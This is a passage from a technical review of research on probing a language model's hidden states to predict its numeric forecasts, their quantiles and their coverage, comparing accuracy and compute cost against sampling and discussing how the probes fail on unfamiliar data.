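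The scale argument doesn't explain this result well. By that argument, a plain MLP fits small numbers poorly because they add little to the squared error. But the table also reports squared error, so poor fits on small numbers should hardly hurt the plain MLP's score. The plain MLP was trained on that same measure, yet it did worse than a probe trained on two other measures.

One possible reason is size, since the factorised probe has two networks with 512 units each and the plain MLP has only one. Piskorz and colleagues don't report a comparison with equal numbers of weights. Classification may also be easier to train than regression, which would fit Khakhar and Buckman's explanation of their own results. The training settings may matter too. Both designs used the same learning rate and hidden layer size, but Piskorz and colleagues don't mention whether they tuned the settings separately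 for the plain MLP.

The results also give little support to the claim that log-scaling favours the largest values. If it did, the log-scaled probe should do well on MSE, which large values dominate. But it matched the other plain MLP on the mean and the median, and its MSE was 57% higher on the greedy output. The gap between the average and the geometric mean may explain part of this, because it grows with the probe's uncertainty about the label, and the greedy output is the hardest of the three targets to predict. Negative labels could also matter, but Piskorz and colleagues don't describe how they took their logarithms.

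The comparison covers only the narrowest of the four ranges. A factorised probe should have its greatest advantage on the combined dataset, where labels range from thousandths to thousands, but the paper doesn't include plain MLPs there. MSE would also compare them poorly, because errors on the largest numbers would dominate it. The median relative error, or a separate MSE for each order of magnitude, would show whether the plain probe loses accuracy on small numbers.

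The paper reports one figure for each combination of probe and target, from a test set of about 1,800 windows, so it is unclear how much retraining the probes would change the results. Piskorz and colleagues conclude that a failed probe doesn't prove the information is missing from the hidden states, since a better-designed probe may still find it. They don't test how simple a successful probe could be. A linear version of the factorised probe, with one weighted sum for each order's score and another for its scaled value, would need about 260,000 weights for D = 1, less than 1% of the 34 million in the MLP version.

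## Accuracy and cost compared with sampling the model

A probe is a useful substitute for sampling if its predictions are close enough to the model's own answers and take less compute. Piskorz and colleagues measured both, mainly on Llama-2-7B.

### How close the probe comes to the model's answers

On a dataset of about 66,000 series that combines all four ranges, the order classifier picked the correct order of magnitude more than 90% of the time for the mean, the median and the greedy output. Many of these cases are easy, because a series that moves between 4,000 and 6,000 will almost certainly continue with another number in the thousands. The paper doesn't report how often a simple rule, such as taking the order of magnitude of the last value in the prompt, would be right.

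To measure precision more finely, the researchers used the dataset with values between −1 and 1. They compared the probe with three simple predictions: the average of the whole dataset, the average of the window in the prompt, and the last value of that window. The table shows the MSE of each against the model's answers.

| Target | Probe | Dataset average | Window average | Last value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
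| Mean | 0.0061 | 0.256 | 0.035 | 0.085 |
| Median | 0.0058 | 0.260 | 0.041 | 0.087 |
| Greedy output | 0.0150 | 0.273 | 0.065 | 0.109 |

For the mean, the probe accounts for about 98% of the variance in the model's answers, while the window average, which needs no language model, accounts for 86%. The probe's MSE is lower than the window average's by 83% for the mean, 86% for the median and 77% for the greedy output.

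The first token can't explain this accuracy. A number between −1 and 1 starts with a 0 or a minus sign, so the first token reveals little more than the sign.

These MSEs correspond to typical errors of about 0.08 for the mean and the median and 0.12 for the greedy output, while the numbers in the prompts have four decimals. If the model is about to write 0.4173, the greedy probe would typically predict something like 0.30 or 0.54. If the errors follow a bell curve, even the first decimal would match only about three times in ten. The true match rate may be higher, since a few large errors can dominate an MSE, but the probe clearly doesn't recover the third and fourth decimals. Rounding to the correct fourth decimal would require an error below 0.00005, more than 2,000 times smaller than 0.12.

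### Other models and other layers

Piskorz and colleagues repeated the test on four more models: Meta's Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its reasoning model R1. The table gives the probe's MSE, then that value as a percentage of the window average's MSE.

| Model | Mean | Median | Greedy output |
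|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.006 (17%) | 0.006 (14%) | 0.015 (23%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.007 (15%) | 0.012 (20%) | 0.016 (22%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.007 (14%) | 0.013 (21%) | 0.018 (24%) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.008 (19%) | 0.012 (26%) | 0.020 (33%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.009 (20%) | 0.013 (23%) | 0.020 (29%) |

The method works on all five models. Llama 3 models put up to three digits in one token, so they write 0.4173 in fewer steps than Llama 2 does, yet their probes are not clearly more accurate. This suggests that probe accuracy depends less than one might expect on how many steps the model takes to write the number.

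Piskorz and colleagues also trained probes on single layers of Llama-2-7B. For the greedy output, probes on the last layers worked best, although the differences between layers were small. For the mean, the probe on layer 30 did noticeably better than the others. Layer 32 may have done worse because no later generation step reads its output.

A probe on eight layers may work better than a probe on one because the layers hold different parts of the answer, or because it has about eight times as many weights. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

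### Accuracy against the true next value

Piskorz and colleagues also compared both the probes and the model with the value that actually came next in each series.

| Forecast | MSE of the probe | MSE of the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.0562 | 0.0555 |
| Median | 0.0561 | 0.0553 |
| Greedy output | 0.0652 | 0.0668 |

The probes forecast about as well as the model they imitate. This is less surprising given that the probe's prediction is only 0.08 from the model's mean, while that mean is typically off by 0.24. Part of the model's error comes from noise in many of the series, which no method can predict.

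The simple predictions did worse, with MSEs of 0.0878 for the window average and 0.1226 for the last value. The researchers also fitted a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for drawing a smooth curve through data and extending it, to each window. Its MSE was 0.0717, so the probe for the mean beat it by 22%.

However, the Gaussian process used only the values in one window, while the probe was trained on about 14,000 windows from the same seven families of functions. A fairer baseline, which the paper doesn't include, would be a small forecasting network trained on the same windows to predict the true next values, without a language model.

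### What the probe is worth in samples

Piskorz and colleagues found that the probe for the mean predicted the true next value with lower error than the average of up to 20–25 samples from the model.

The formula for the error of an average shows what this means. If V is the variance of the model's samples, averaged over the windows, then an average of N samples has an expected squared error of

E(N) = E(∞) + V/N

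where E(∞) is the error with unlimited samples. The paper gives an error of 0.0555 for 100 samples, and the average matches the probe's 0.0562 at somewhere between 20 and 25. These two points imply that V is about 0.02 and E(∞) about 0.0553. A single sample would then have an error of about 0.076, five samples 0.059 and twenty samples 0.056.

Most of the benefit of sampling therefore comes from the first few samples. The error curve is nearly flat where it crosses the probe's error, so a tiny change in the probe's error moves the crossing point a long way. With about 1,800 test windows and normally distributed errors, the gap of 0.0007 between the probe and the 100-sample mean has a standard error of about 0.0009. If the gap shifted by one standard error against the probe, the probe would only match the mean of about 11 samples. If it shifted by the same amount in the probe's favour, the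 probe would beat the mean of any number of samples. The estimate of 20–25 samples is therefore rough, and it is safer to conclude that the probe and the mean of many samples are about equally good forecasts on this dataset.

The same estimate of V gives a very different result when we ask how many samples it takes to get as close to *the model's mean* as the probe does. The squared distance from the model's true mean is V/N for an N-sample average and about 0.006 for the probe. These are equal when N is between three and four, so the probe approximates the model's mean only as well as an average of three or four samples.

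The two answers differ because the probe's departures from the model tend to be toward the true value. If these departures were unrelated to the model's mistakes, the squared errors would add up, and the probe's error against the true value would be 0.0061 + 0.0555 = 0.0616. The measured error is 0.0562, so some of the departures must cancel the model's mistakes. This is probably because the probe learns patterns that hold across thousands of windows and does not reproduce quirks, some of them errors, in the model's answer to a particular window.

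If all three figures come from the same windows, averaging the probe's prediction with the model's 100-sample mean would give an error of about 0.0543, lower than either alone. Averaging would save no computation, but the lower error would show that the probe is not just a noisier copy of the model.

### Why the greedy output is hardest to predict

The greedy output had the highest MSE in all five models. Piskorz and colleagues suggest that this is because it depends on the decoding process. A small change in the probabilities can change the output by a large amount.

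The probe's error is larger for the greedy output than for the mean partly because greedy outputs vary more. In Llama-2-7B, the probe's MSE is about 2.5 times as large for the greedy output (0.015) as for the mean (0.006), but the window average's MSE is also 1.9 times as large. If the probe had removed the same share of the window average's error for both targets, its MSE for the greedy output would have been about 0.011. The wider spread therefore accounts for more than half of the gap in the probe's MSE.

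The median is about as easy to predict as the mean in Llama-2-7B, but its MSE is 44–86% higher than the mean's in the other four models. On the researchers' explanation, the two should be about equally easy to predict in every model, because the median doesn't depend on how the tokeniser splits a number. But a median can jump too, when the model's answers form two separate groups of nearly equal probability. Jumps may therefore affect prediction error more than whether a target is an explicit function of the predictive distribution.

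It is also unclear how much the greedy probe captures beyond the centre of the distribution. The greedy output's MSE against the true next value is 0.0113 higher than the mean's. If the mean is a well-calibrated forecast, this difference is the average squared distance between the greedy output and the mean. Using the model's exact mean to predict the greedy output would then give an MSE of 0.0113, lower than the greedy probe's 0.0150. However, the greedy probe forecasts the true value noticeably worse than the mean probe does, so the two don't make the same predictions. Scoring the mean probe against the greedy outputs would help settle this.

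### Time and operations

Piskorz and colleagues timed Llama-2-7B on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, using 100 series of 20 values each. Getting the hidden states and running the probe took 0.034 seconds. Sampling took much longer:

| Samples | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | 1.59 | 1.62 | 1.71 | 1.83 | 2.35 | 3.28 |

The first sample takes 1.59 seconds, and each additional one adds only about 0.017 seconds because the chip generates the samples in parallel. The delay therefore depends mainly on the number of sequential steps.

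The measured time for a single sample looks too high. A number such as 0.4173 takes seven tokens, including the closing comma, and seven passes at 0.034 seconds each would take about 0.24 seconds. The measured time is enough for 47 passes. Perhaps the software generated a fixed number of tokens and discarded everything after the first number. If the sampler stopped at the comma, the probe might be closer to seven times faster than one sample, rather than the 47 times reported in the paper.

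The researchers also count arithmetic operations. A model with seven billion parameters needs about 14 billion operations per token, or 70 billion to sample a five-digit number once, while the probe needs 34 million, about 2,000 times fewer. The count leaves out reading the prompt because both methods require it, but that step accounts for by far the most computation in using the probe.

A prompt of 20 values with four decimals takes roughly 160 tokens, at about eight tokens per value including the comma and the space. At 14 billion operations per token, reading the prompt takes about 2.24 trillion operations, and the probe adds almost nothing. This reading also gives the probabilities for the first token of the answer, so each sample needs six more passes, or 84 billion operations, if the software reads the prompt once and reuses the result for every sample.

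| Method | Operations (trillions) | Relative to the probe | Measured time relative to the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 2.24 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 sample | 2.32 | 1.04 | 47 |
| 20 samples | 3.92 | 1.75 | 54 |
| 100 samples | 10.64 | 4.75 | 96 |

The probe uses only about 4% fewer operations than drawing one sample and 43% fewer than drawing twenty. It saves a much larger share of the time, because the chip can process all 160 prompt tokens at once but must generate new tokens one after another. For each new token, it loads all seven billion parameters from memory to do comparatively little arithmetic.

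A person waiting for a single forecast cares about the delay, which is much shorter with the probe. A company that runs thousands of forecasts together can keep the chip busy by processing many series in parallel, so its costs will follow the number of operations more closely.

Probing an earlier layer could reduce the number of operations further, since the network could stop there. Stopping at layer 16 would halve the computation needed to process the prompt. This might be worth the loss of accuracy when predicting the greedy output, for which accuracy differed little between layers.

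### When a probe pays for itself

The probe also has costs before its first prediction. Generating the labelled data for one of the four ranges took up to 10 hours, and training one probe took up to 4. Dividing these 14 hours by the time saved per forecast gives the number of forecasts needed to recover the cost:

| Alternative to the probe | Seconds saved per forecast | Forecasts to break even |
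|---|---|---|
| 1 sample | 1.56 | 32,000 |
| 20 samples | 1.80 | 28,000 |
| 100 samples | 3.25 | 16,000 |

These figures are correct only if all the work ran on the same hardware, which it probably didn't. Labelling 33,600 windows at 3.28 seconds each would take about 31 hours on one H100, so the researchers must have used several chips or processed several windows at once. With 31 hours of labelling and 4 of training, the break-even point against 20 samples rises to about 69,000 forecasts.

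The operation count gives a better estimate for a user who runs everything in large batches. Labelling takes about 33,600 × 10.64 trillion operations, and each forecast saves 1.68 trillion compared with 20 samples. The probe therefore has to make about 213,000 forecasts to save as many operations as labelling used, and more if training the probe is counted.

A retailer that forecasts sales of 10,000 products every day would reach any of these numbers within a month. An analyst who makes 50 forecasts a day would need at least a year and a half before the probe saved computing time overall compared with drawing 20 samples per forecast. Predicting a second target, such as the median as well as the mean, requires another probe and up to four more hours of training, but no new samples. Switching to a new language model requires both new samples and new training. The calculation assumes that the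 probe stays accurate on the user's data, which may differ from its training data.

One sample per window is enough to train a probe for the mean. Based on the operation count, this would reduce the computation needed for labelling by a factor of about 4.6, though the noisier labels might require more windows.

### Other ways to improve a model's numbers

The probe reduces the computation needed to obtain the model's answers without changing them. Other methods are meant to improve the answers, either by using the model's probabilities differently or by training the model further.

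The smallest change is to the decoding rule. Lukasik and colleagues, for example, report the mean or median instead of the most probable answer. They can estimate the mean from samples or calculate it by weighting each possible answer by its probability. The calculation is practical for ratings from one to five, where the model has to score only five answers, but less practical for numbers between −1 and 1 with four decimals, which have 20,001 possible values.

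This rule depends on how accurate the model's probabilities are. *Better Autoregressive Regression with LLMs via Regression-Aware Fine-Tuning* (Lukasik, Meng and colleagues, 2025) proves that even a small error in the probabilities can cause a large error in the mean. For example, moving 1% of the probability from 0 to 1,000 raises the mean by 10. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't prevent this, because it maximises the probability of the correct tokens without accounting for how far off the other numbers are. If the right answer is 1, it penalises probability on 100 and on 1,000 in much the same way.

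Their remedy is to fine-tune the model on the squared error of its mean:

loss = (y* − Σ p(y) · y)²

Here y* is the correct answer and p(y) is the probability the model gives to each number y on a fixed list. The method did best in the comparison across several datasets and models. It also beat predictive heads, which are small output layers that read a number from the model's internal values, much like a probe. Unlike probe training, training these heads also adjusts the language model and uses correct answers as targets instead of the model's own answers.

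In the same paper, the list surprisingly needs to include only the smallest and largest possible answers. On a scale from 0 to 10, a model can express 7.3 by giving probability 0.73 to 10 and 0.27 to 0. But these probabilities would no longer show how uncertain the model is, because the loss depends only on the distribution's mean.

Methods that predict quantiles keep this information. A quantile is a value that a given share of outcomes falls below, so the median is the 50% quantile. *Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction* (2025) describes a model with one output layer per quantile on its last hidden state, where the model and output layers are fine-tuned together.

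Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context*, argue that predicting the whole distribution from one hidden state creates a bottleneck. They add 99 special tokens to the end of the prompt, one for each quantile from 1% to 99%. Each token has its own hidden state and can draw on different parts of the text. A single linear layer, shared by all 99 tokens, turns each hidden state into a number. The prompt also includes similar examples from a database and the distribution of outcomes for each.

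They fine-tuned models from Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models, to predict Airbnb listing prices and how long a question on the programming site Stack Overflow takes to get an answer. The table shows the average percentage error on the Airbnb data for three model sizes. For the last two columns, the prompt included eight similar examples.

| Model | Separate output layers | With similar examples | With examples and quantile tokens |
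|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 32.60 | 29.27 | 27.18 |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.31 | 27.78 | 26.89 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.02 | 26.64 | 26.56 |

Most of the improvement comes from the similar examples. The quantile tokens add 2.1 percentage points for the smallest of these models but less than 0.1 for the largest. They also narrow the predicted intervals, by about half for the 8B model and by three quarters for the 1.7B model. Narrower intervals are only an improvement if they still contain the outcomes as often as they should. For the 8B model, a score for the whole predicted distribution was slightly worse with the quantile tokens (0.47) than without them (0.48), where higher is better.

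Like the probe, these models need no token-by-token generation. But they must be trained on real outcomes, and Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues kept only listings and questions with at least four observed outcomes each. The probe needs only the language model's own samples for training, so it also works where nobody knows the right answers.

For the artificial time series, however, the true next value is usually available, because each window comes from a longer series. A researcher could therefore train the same probe on the true values, using the same hidden states and a frozen language model, and avoid up to 10 hours of sampling for each range. This probe would no longer predict what the model will write, but it might well forecast the series better than a probe trained to imitate the model.

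## Reading the spread of the model's answers

Piskorz and colleagues trained a second magnitude-factorised probe to predict how spread out the model's possible answers are, which a predicted mean or median doesn't show. The probe predicts seven quantiles of the model's predictive distribution. The quantile at level τ is the smallest number for which the probability of an answer at or below it is at least τ.

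The seven levels are 0.025, 0.05, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.95 and 0.975. The first and last mark the ends of an interval that should hold 95% of the model's answers, 0.05 and 0.95 do the same for 90%, and 0.25 and 0.75 for 50%. The width of the 50% interval is the interquartile range, a common measure of spread.

A user needs far more samples of the model's answer to estimate a 95% interval than to estimate a usable mean, because on average only one sample in forty falls below the 0.025 quantile, which is the interval's lower end.

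### The pinball loss

Squared error leads a probe to the mean and absolute error leads it to the median. For other quantiles, the usual choice is the pinball loss, which charges different rates for predictions that are too low and too high. For a prediction q and an outcome y, it is

τ · (y − q) if y is at least q

(1 − τ) · (q − y) if y is below q

Suppose a model's five answers to a prompt are 10, 12, 13, 15 and 30, and the level is 0.75. Each unit by which the prediction falls short of an answer costs 0.75, and each unit by which it exceeds an answer costs 0.25. The total loss over the five answers is:

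| Prediction | 10 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 22.50 | 17.00 | 15.25 | 13.75 | 15.00 | 17.50 |

The best prediction is 15. This is the 0.75 quantile because four of the five answers are at or below 15 and only three are at or below 13. Raising the prediction slightly above 15 would reduce the loss on the one larger answer by 0.75 per unit, but increase the total loss on the other four by 4 · 0.25 = 1 per unit. In general, the decreases and increases balance when a share τ of the answers lies below the prediction.

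If the 30 were 3,000, the best prediction would still be 15, because it matters only that this answer is above the prediction.

The pinball loss also weakens the original argument for splitting a number into order of magnitude and scaled value, because a shortfall of 500 produces no larger a gradient at a plain probe's output than a shortfall of 0.05. The factorised design may still help a probe produce numbers of very different sizes, but Piskorz and colleagues compared factorised and plain probes only for the greedy output, the mean and the median.

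### One pair of networks per quantile

Each of the seven quantile levels has its own order classifier and value regressor. If a series is heading for about 100, the 0.05 quantile might be 96 and the 0.95 quantile 104, which have orders of magnitude 1 and 2. The paper's compute estimate assumes seven separate models with 34 million weights each, or about 235 million operations per forecast. That is about 0.01% of the computation needed to read a prompt of 20 values.

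The researchers train the classifiers and regressors together on a weighted sum of the classification loss (weight 100) and the pinball loss (weight 50). They compute the pinball loss on the model's individual samples, so they can reuse the 100 samples per window that they drew for the means and medians.

When a probe is trained on individual samples, a wide interval can reflect the probe's uncertainty about the model as well as the spread of the model's own answers. Suppose the probe can't distinguish two equally common kinds of window, one where the model's answers are all close to 0.1 and one where they are all close to 0.5. Its best 95% interval then runs from about 0.1 to about 0.5, although the model's answers to any one window hardly vary. If the probe were instead trained to match each window's own quantiles under squared error, it would predict about 0.3 at every quantile level,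 and its interval would contain none of the answers. Training on samples therefore gives better coverage. Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues, whose training data consist of observed quantiles, analyse which property of the distribution each loss function optimises.

### Coverage

Piskorz and colleagues measured coverage by counting how many of a test window's 100 samples fell inside the predicted interval and averaging over windows. The table gives the percentages for two models. D is the limit on the size of the numbers in each dataset.

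| D | Llama-2-7B, 50% interval | 90% interval | 95% interval | Phi-3.5-mini, 50% interval | 90% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.0 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 49.9 | 89.3 | 94.3 |
| 10 | 52.7 | 91.3 | 96.1 | 50.9 | 89.3 | 95.1 |
| 1,000 | 51.4 | 90.7 | 95.7 | 47.6 | 88.0 | 93.3 |
| 10,000 | 48.2 | 90.5 | 95.4 | 47.3 | 87.3 | 93.8 |

All figures for Llama-2-7B are within three percentage points of their targets, and Llama-3-8B's 90% intervals contain 90.4–91.8% of its samples. Phi-3.5-mini does slightly worse on large values. Its 90% intervals for D = 10,000 miss 12.7% of the samples instead of 10%.

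*Understanding the Undercoverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) notes that quantile regression reaches the right coverage in theory as the amount of data grows, but that in practice its intervals are often too narrow. The 90% and 95% intervals for Llama-2-7B are slightly too wide instead. However, if the training and test windows overlap, these tests may be a little too easy.

Good average coverage is also weak evidence that a probe reads the spread from the hidden states. A probe could ignore the hidden states and predict the same interval for every window, from the 0.025 to the 0.975 quantile of the pooled training samples. On similar test data, this interval would contain about 95% of the samples, even though it would be far too wide for a clean sine wave and would miss most of the answers for some other windows.

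The standard errors in the paper suggest that coverage varies a lot between windows. For D = 1, the 50% interval's coverage has a standard error of 0.4 points over about 1,800 test windows. If the researchers calculated it across windows, the standard deviation between windows is about 0.4 · √1,800 ≈ 17 points. For D = 10, the same calculation gives about 27 points. Having only 100 samples per window would produce a standard deviation of 5 points. So an interval meant to hold half of the model's answers often holds less than a third or more than two thirds of them.

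For the 95% interval at D = 10,000, the standard deviation of coverage across windows is roughly 15 points. Since coverage can't exceed 100%, an average of 95.4% with this much variation means the interval contains far too few of the samples in some windows. For example, it might contain 98% of the samples in 97 out of 100 windows, but only 10% in the other three.

A stricter test would measure coverage separately for different kinds of series. Duchi, in *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, studies guarantees that an interval has the right coverage within a group of inputs and not just on average. Piskorz and colleagues separate the results by value range, but each range mixes smooth waves with random numbers. Reporting coverage separately for each would show whether the probe's intervals are too narrow for the random numbers and too wide for the smooth waves.

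### The interquartile range

A constant interval can also have good average coverage, so comparing widths gives better evidence that the probe reads the spread. Piskorz and colleagues plotted each window's predicted interquartile range against the interquartile range of its samples, dividing both by the median. They report a strong correlation, with points close to the diagonal where the two are equal, which a constant interval couldn't produce.

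Dividing by the median removes agreement that comes only from scale, since series in the thousands tend to have wider ranges than series in the tenths. But dividing the sampled and predicted ranges by the same number can also create agreement. Suppose one window has a median of 0.01, a sampled range of 0.1 and a predicted range of 0.2, and a second has a median of 1, a sampled range of 0.2 and a predicted range of 0.1. The probe has wrongly predicted that the first window has the wider range. After division, the sampled values are 10 and 0.2 and the predicted values are 20 and 0.1, so the first window is now wider by both measures. When medians are near zero, as is common in the dataset for D = 1, the shared divisor can produce much of the correlation. Comparing undivided ranges among windows with similar medians would avoid the problem.

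The researchers also trained quantile probes on single layers of Llama-2-7B. The median, like the mean, was easiest to read around layer 30, while information about the interquartile range was spread more evenly over layers 16 to 32. Combining several layers again worked better than using one.

Even accurate quantiles leave out some of the distribution's shape. If the model gives half its probability to numbers near 100 and half to numbers near 900, the 50% interval runs from about 100 to about 900 and contains hundreds of values the model would almost never write.

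### Errors at the outer quantiles

The probe is much less accurate at the outer quantiles than at the median. The table shows the average absolute difference between each predicted quantile and the same quantile of the 100 samples for Llama-2-7B.

| D | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 3.12 | 2.16 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 1.91 | 3.26 |
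| 1,000 | 111 | 62 | 15 | 12 | 14 | 46 | 116 |
| 10,000 | 843 | 380 | 120 | 100 | 119 | 483 | 1,172 |

The errors at the two outermost quantile levels are about 8 to 12 times those at the median, partly because the labels there are noisier. On average, only 2.5 of the 100 samples lie below the true 0.025 quantile, and about 8% of the time none do. For a bell-shaped distribution, though, this noise would make the label at 0.025 only about twice as uncertain as the median label. The rest of the difference probably comes from long tails, where the few extreme samples are far apart and the quantile can move a long way without passing many of them.

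An average error of 0.58 is still surprisingly large for a dataset whose medians all lie between −1 and 1. The model's samples have an estimated variance of about 0.02, or a standard deviation of 0.14. If they were normally distributed, the 0.025 quantile would be about 0.28 below the centre, so the average error is about twice the distance the probe has to predict. A few windows with very large errors could explain this. The dataset's filter limits the mean, the median and the greedy output, but three samples near 20 among a hundred small ones would pass it and put the 0.975 quantile near 20. If such windows do raise the average, the median error at each level would be a better guide to a typical forecast.

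Top-p sampling also makes the outer quantiles less meaningful because it trims unlikely outputs. If it removes 5% of the model's full probability, all of it outside the predicted interval, then an interval that holds 95% of the samples would hold only about 90% of samples drawn without trimming.

### Quantiles in the wrong order

The 0.975 quantile can never be smaller than the 0.95 quantile, but the method as described doesn't enforce this order in its predictions. Separate networks produce them, so the probe could predict 0.42 for the lower level and 0.40 for the higher one. Mistakes are especially likely near a power of ten, where the classifiers for adjacent quantiles may predict different orders of magnitude. Sorting the seven predictions would restore the order but wouldn't fix the underlying errors.

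A model that predicts a whole distribution avoids crossing quantiles, because it computes them all from the same probabilities. *Forecasting Emerges from Auto-Regressive Pretraining* reports forecasts with non-crossing quantiles, taken from a language model's distribution over output tokens in one pass through the model.

### The model's spread and the true next value

Coverage here is the share of the model's own answers that an interval contains, so an interval with 95% coverage can still miss the true next value most of the time.

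Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, separate four sources of variation in a language model's output: the input, the model's parameters, its token probabilities and the decoding process. The 100 samples come from one prompt and one fixed model, so their spread reflects only the token probabilities and the decoding process. It doesn't show how much the forecast would change if the user wrote the series with fewer decimals or used a differently trained model.

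For the series between −1 and 1, a rough calculation suggests that Llama-2-7B is overconfident. If its predictive distribution were accurate, the squared error of its mean would on average equal the variance of its answers. The squared error is 0.0555, but the estimated variance is only 0.02. If the answers and the errors were both normally distributed, an interval containing exactly 95% of the model's answers would contain the true next value about 76% of the time.

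Other studies found similar overconfidence when they compared models' intervals with the truth. In *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025), intervals meant to contain the right answer 99% of the time did so only 65% of the time on average. The paper attributes this to models behaving as if they were sampling from a distribution with its tails cut off, as happens in top-p sampling. In *QuantSightBench* (2026), a test of numerical forecasting, most models' intervals contained the true value more than 80% of the time when that value was between 1 and 10, but less than 65% when it was above 100,000.

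Conformal prediction can correct this if some true values are available. In a simple version, the researcher sets aside series whose next values are known and adds the same margin to both ends of every interval, just large enough for 95% of those values to fall inside. After an adjustment based on conformal prediction, the 99% intervals in *LLMs are Overconfident* contained 99% of the right answers. The Winkler score, which adds a penalty for missed answers to an interval's width, fell by 54%. The same correction would work on the probe's intervals without retraining, but a single margin for all series would guarantee the right coverage only on average.

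## Failures on new lengths, scales and datasets

Piskorz and colleagues tested only the quantile probes on unfamiliar series. Their results apply directly to the median, which is one of the seven quantiles, but only by inference to the mean and the greedy output. The inference is fairly safe for failures caused by a number's size, because all the probes have the same inputs and two-part design. It is less safe for small losses of accuracy, because the probes for the mean and the greedy output minimise a different error and are trained in two stages.

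The tests again measure coverage. On familiar series, Llama-2-7B's 90% intervals contained about 91% of the model's answers.

### Shorter and longer prompts

The researchers trained one probe on windows of 3 to 40 values and another on windows of 10 to 20 values. They tested both on windows shorter than 10 or longer than 20, using the dataset for D = 1. Both probes were reasonably well calibrated, but the coverage of the probe trained on 10 to 20 values was slightly further from its targets, especially at lengths far from its training range.

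Some of this difference may come from having less training data, not just from unfamiliar lengths. Only five of the twelve fixed window lengths (10, 13, 15, 17 and 20) lie in the restricted range. The restricted probe therefore had fewer than half as many examples, unless the researchers made the two training sets equally large, which the paper doesn't mention.

Generalising to shorter windows is probably harder than generalising to longer ones. Three values give little information about how high a wave will rise or when it will turn, so the model's answers should be widely spread. A probe trained on windows of 10 to 20 values had fewer such cases in its training data, so it has to predict wider intervals than were usual there.

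The longest windows in the test have 40 values, only twice the restricted probe's maximum. At about eight tokens per value, Llama-2-7B's limit of 4,096 tokens allows roughly 500 values. Forecasting daily sales from a year of data would require a prompt about nine times as long as any in the study.

### Real series

For the next test, Piskorz and colleagues used 31 datasets from Darts, a software library for time series, and the Monash archive, a public collection of forecasting data. The datasets include daily births in the United States, monthly airline passengers and sunspot counts. They took at most 50 series from each Monash dataset and cut up to 120 windows from each series, at the same twelve lengths as before, for a total of about 45,000 windows.

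They compared three ways of training the probe:

| Training data | Test data | Answers inside the 90% interval | Answers outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 80% of the real windows | The other 20% | 88.5% | 11.5% |
| Real windows from 80% of the datasets | Datasets not used in training | 82.1% | 17.9% |
| Synthetic windows from all four ranges | Real windows | 67.7% | 32.3% |

The second row combines five probes, each trained without a different fifth of the datasets, so that every dataset serves as test data once.

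The first row shows that the method works beyond artificial waves. When every dataset is represented in training, the intervals miss only slightly more than the intended 10% of answers. On new datasets they miss nearly twice the intended share, although Piskorz and colleagues call this a slight downgrade. The synthetic probe's intervals miss more than three times the intended share.

The synthetic probe's average coverage of 67.7% seems to combine two very different outcomes. Its standard error is 0.4 points, so if the researchers tested the probe on the same 9,000 or so windows as the first probe, its coverage has a standard deviation of about 38 points across windows. The maximum possible with that average is 47 points. Intervals that worked properly on three quarters of the windows and missed every answer on the rest would produce almost exactly this average and standard deviation.

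The paper's results for individual datasets are consistent with this. The synthetic probe predicted the median well on some datasets and badly on others. Piskorz and colleagues suspect that the main cause is the range of the numbers, since the model's answers on the real data vary in size from about 10⁻³ to 10¹³.

Other forecasting methods also lose coverage on new data. *Feature Fitted Online Conformal Prediction for Deep Time Series Forecasting Model* (2025) describes an experiment that added two linear layers to forecasting networks to predict the 5% and 95% quantiles, which should have 90% of the true values between them. On PEMS08, a road-traffic dataset with many series forecast together, the interval could contain less than half of the true values for the worst series. The paper attributes such failures to distribution shift, a difference between the training and test data. Its intervals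 are meant to contain the true values rather than a model's answers, but the remedy is similar in both cases, which is to check coverage on the new data and adjust the intervals.

This is easier for a probe, because the language model can supply answers for any series. A user could draw 100 samples from the model for each of 50 windows from the new dataset, then widen the probe's intervals until they contain 90% of the samples. The sampling would take less than three minutes at the speed measured on an H100. This should work well if the intervals are only somewhat too narrow, but it can't fix a probe whose predictions are thousands of times too small.

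### Numbers larger than any in training

The synthetic probe has eight classes for the order of magnitude, from −3 to 4, but the median's training labels go up only to order 3, which covers numbers from 1,000 up to 10,000.

Suppose the model's median answer is 3 × 10⁹, or three billion. The correct order is 9, but the classifier has to divide its probability among the eight orders it has. If it picks order 4, the regressor would have to return a scaled value of 300,000 to give the right answer:

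300,000 × 10⁴ = 3 × 10⁹

At order 3, the median regressor would have to return a scaled value of three million, but every scaled median in training was below 10 in absolute value. If it stays in that range, its prediction can't exceed 100,000, which is 30,000 times too small. The networks that predict the two ends of the interval have the same limitation, so the interval would probably contain none of the model's answers.

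The probe also gives no warning when it fails. The classifier's probabilities always add up to one over the available orders of magnitude, so it can assign a high probability to one of them even when none is right. According to *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures* (2020), good intervals should widen and keep their coverage as data become less familiar. Intervals that end below 100,000 can't widen enough to cover values in the billions.

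Training on real data solves the problem only for orders of magnitude that occur in the training set. Piskorz and colleagues set the range of classes from the smallest and largest orders in the training data. If the dataset with the largest numbers is left out of training, the probe may have no examples of the orders it needs to predict. This could explain some of the drop from 88.5% to 82.1%.

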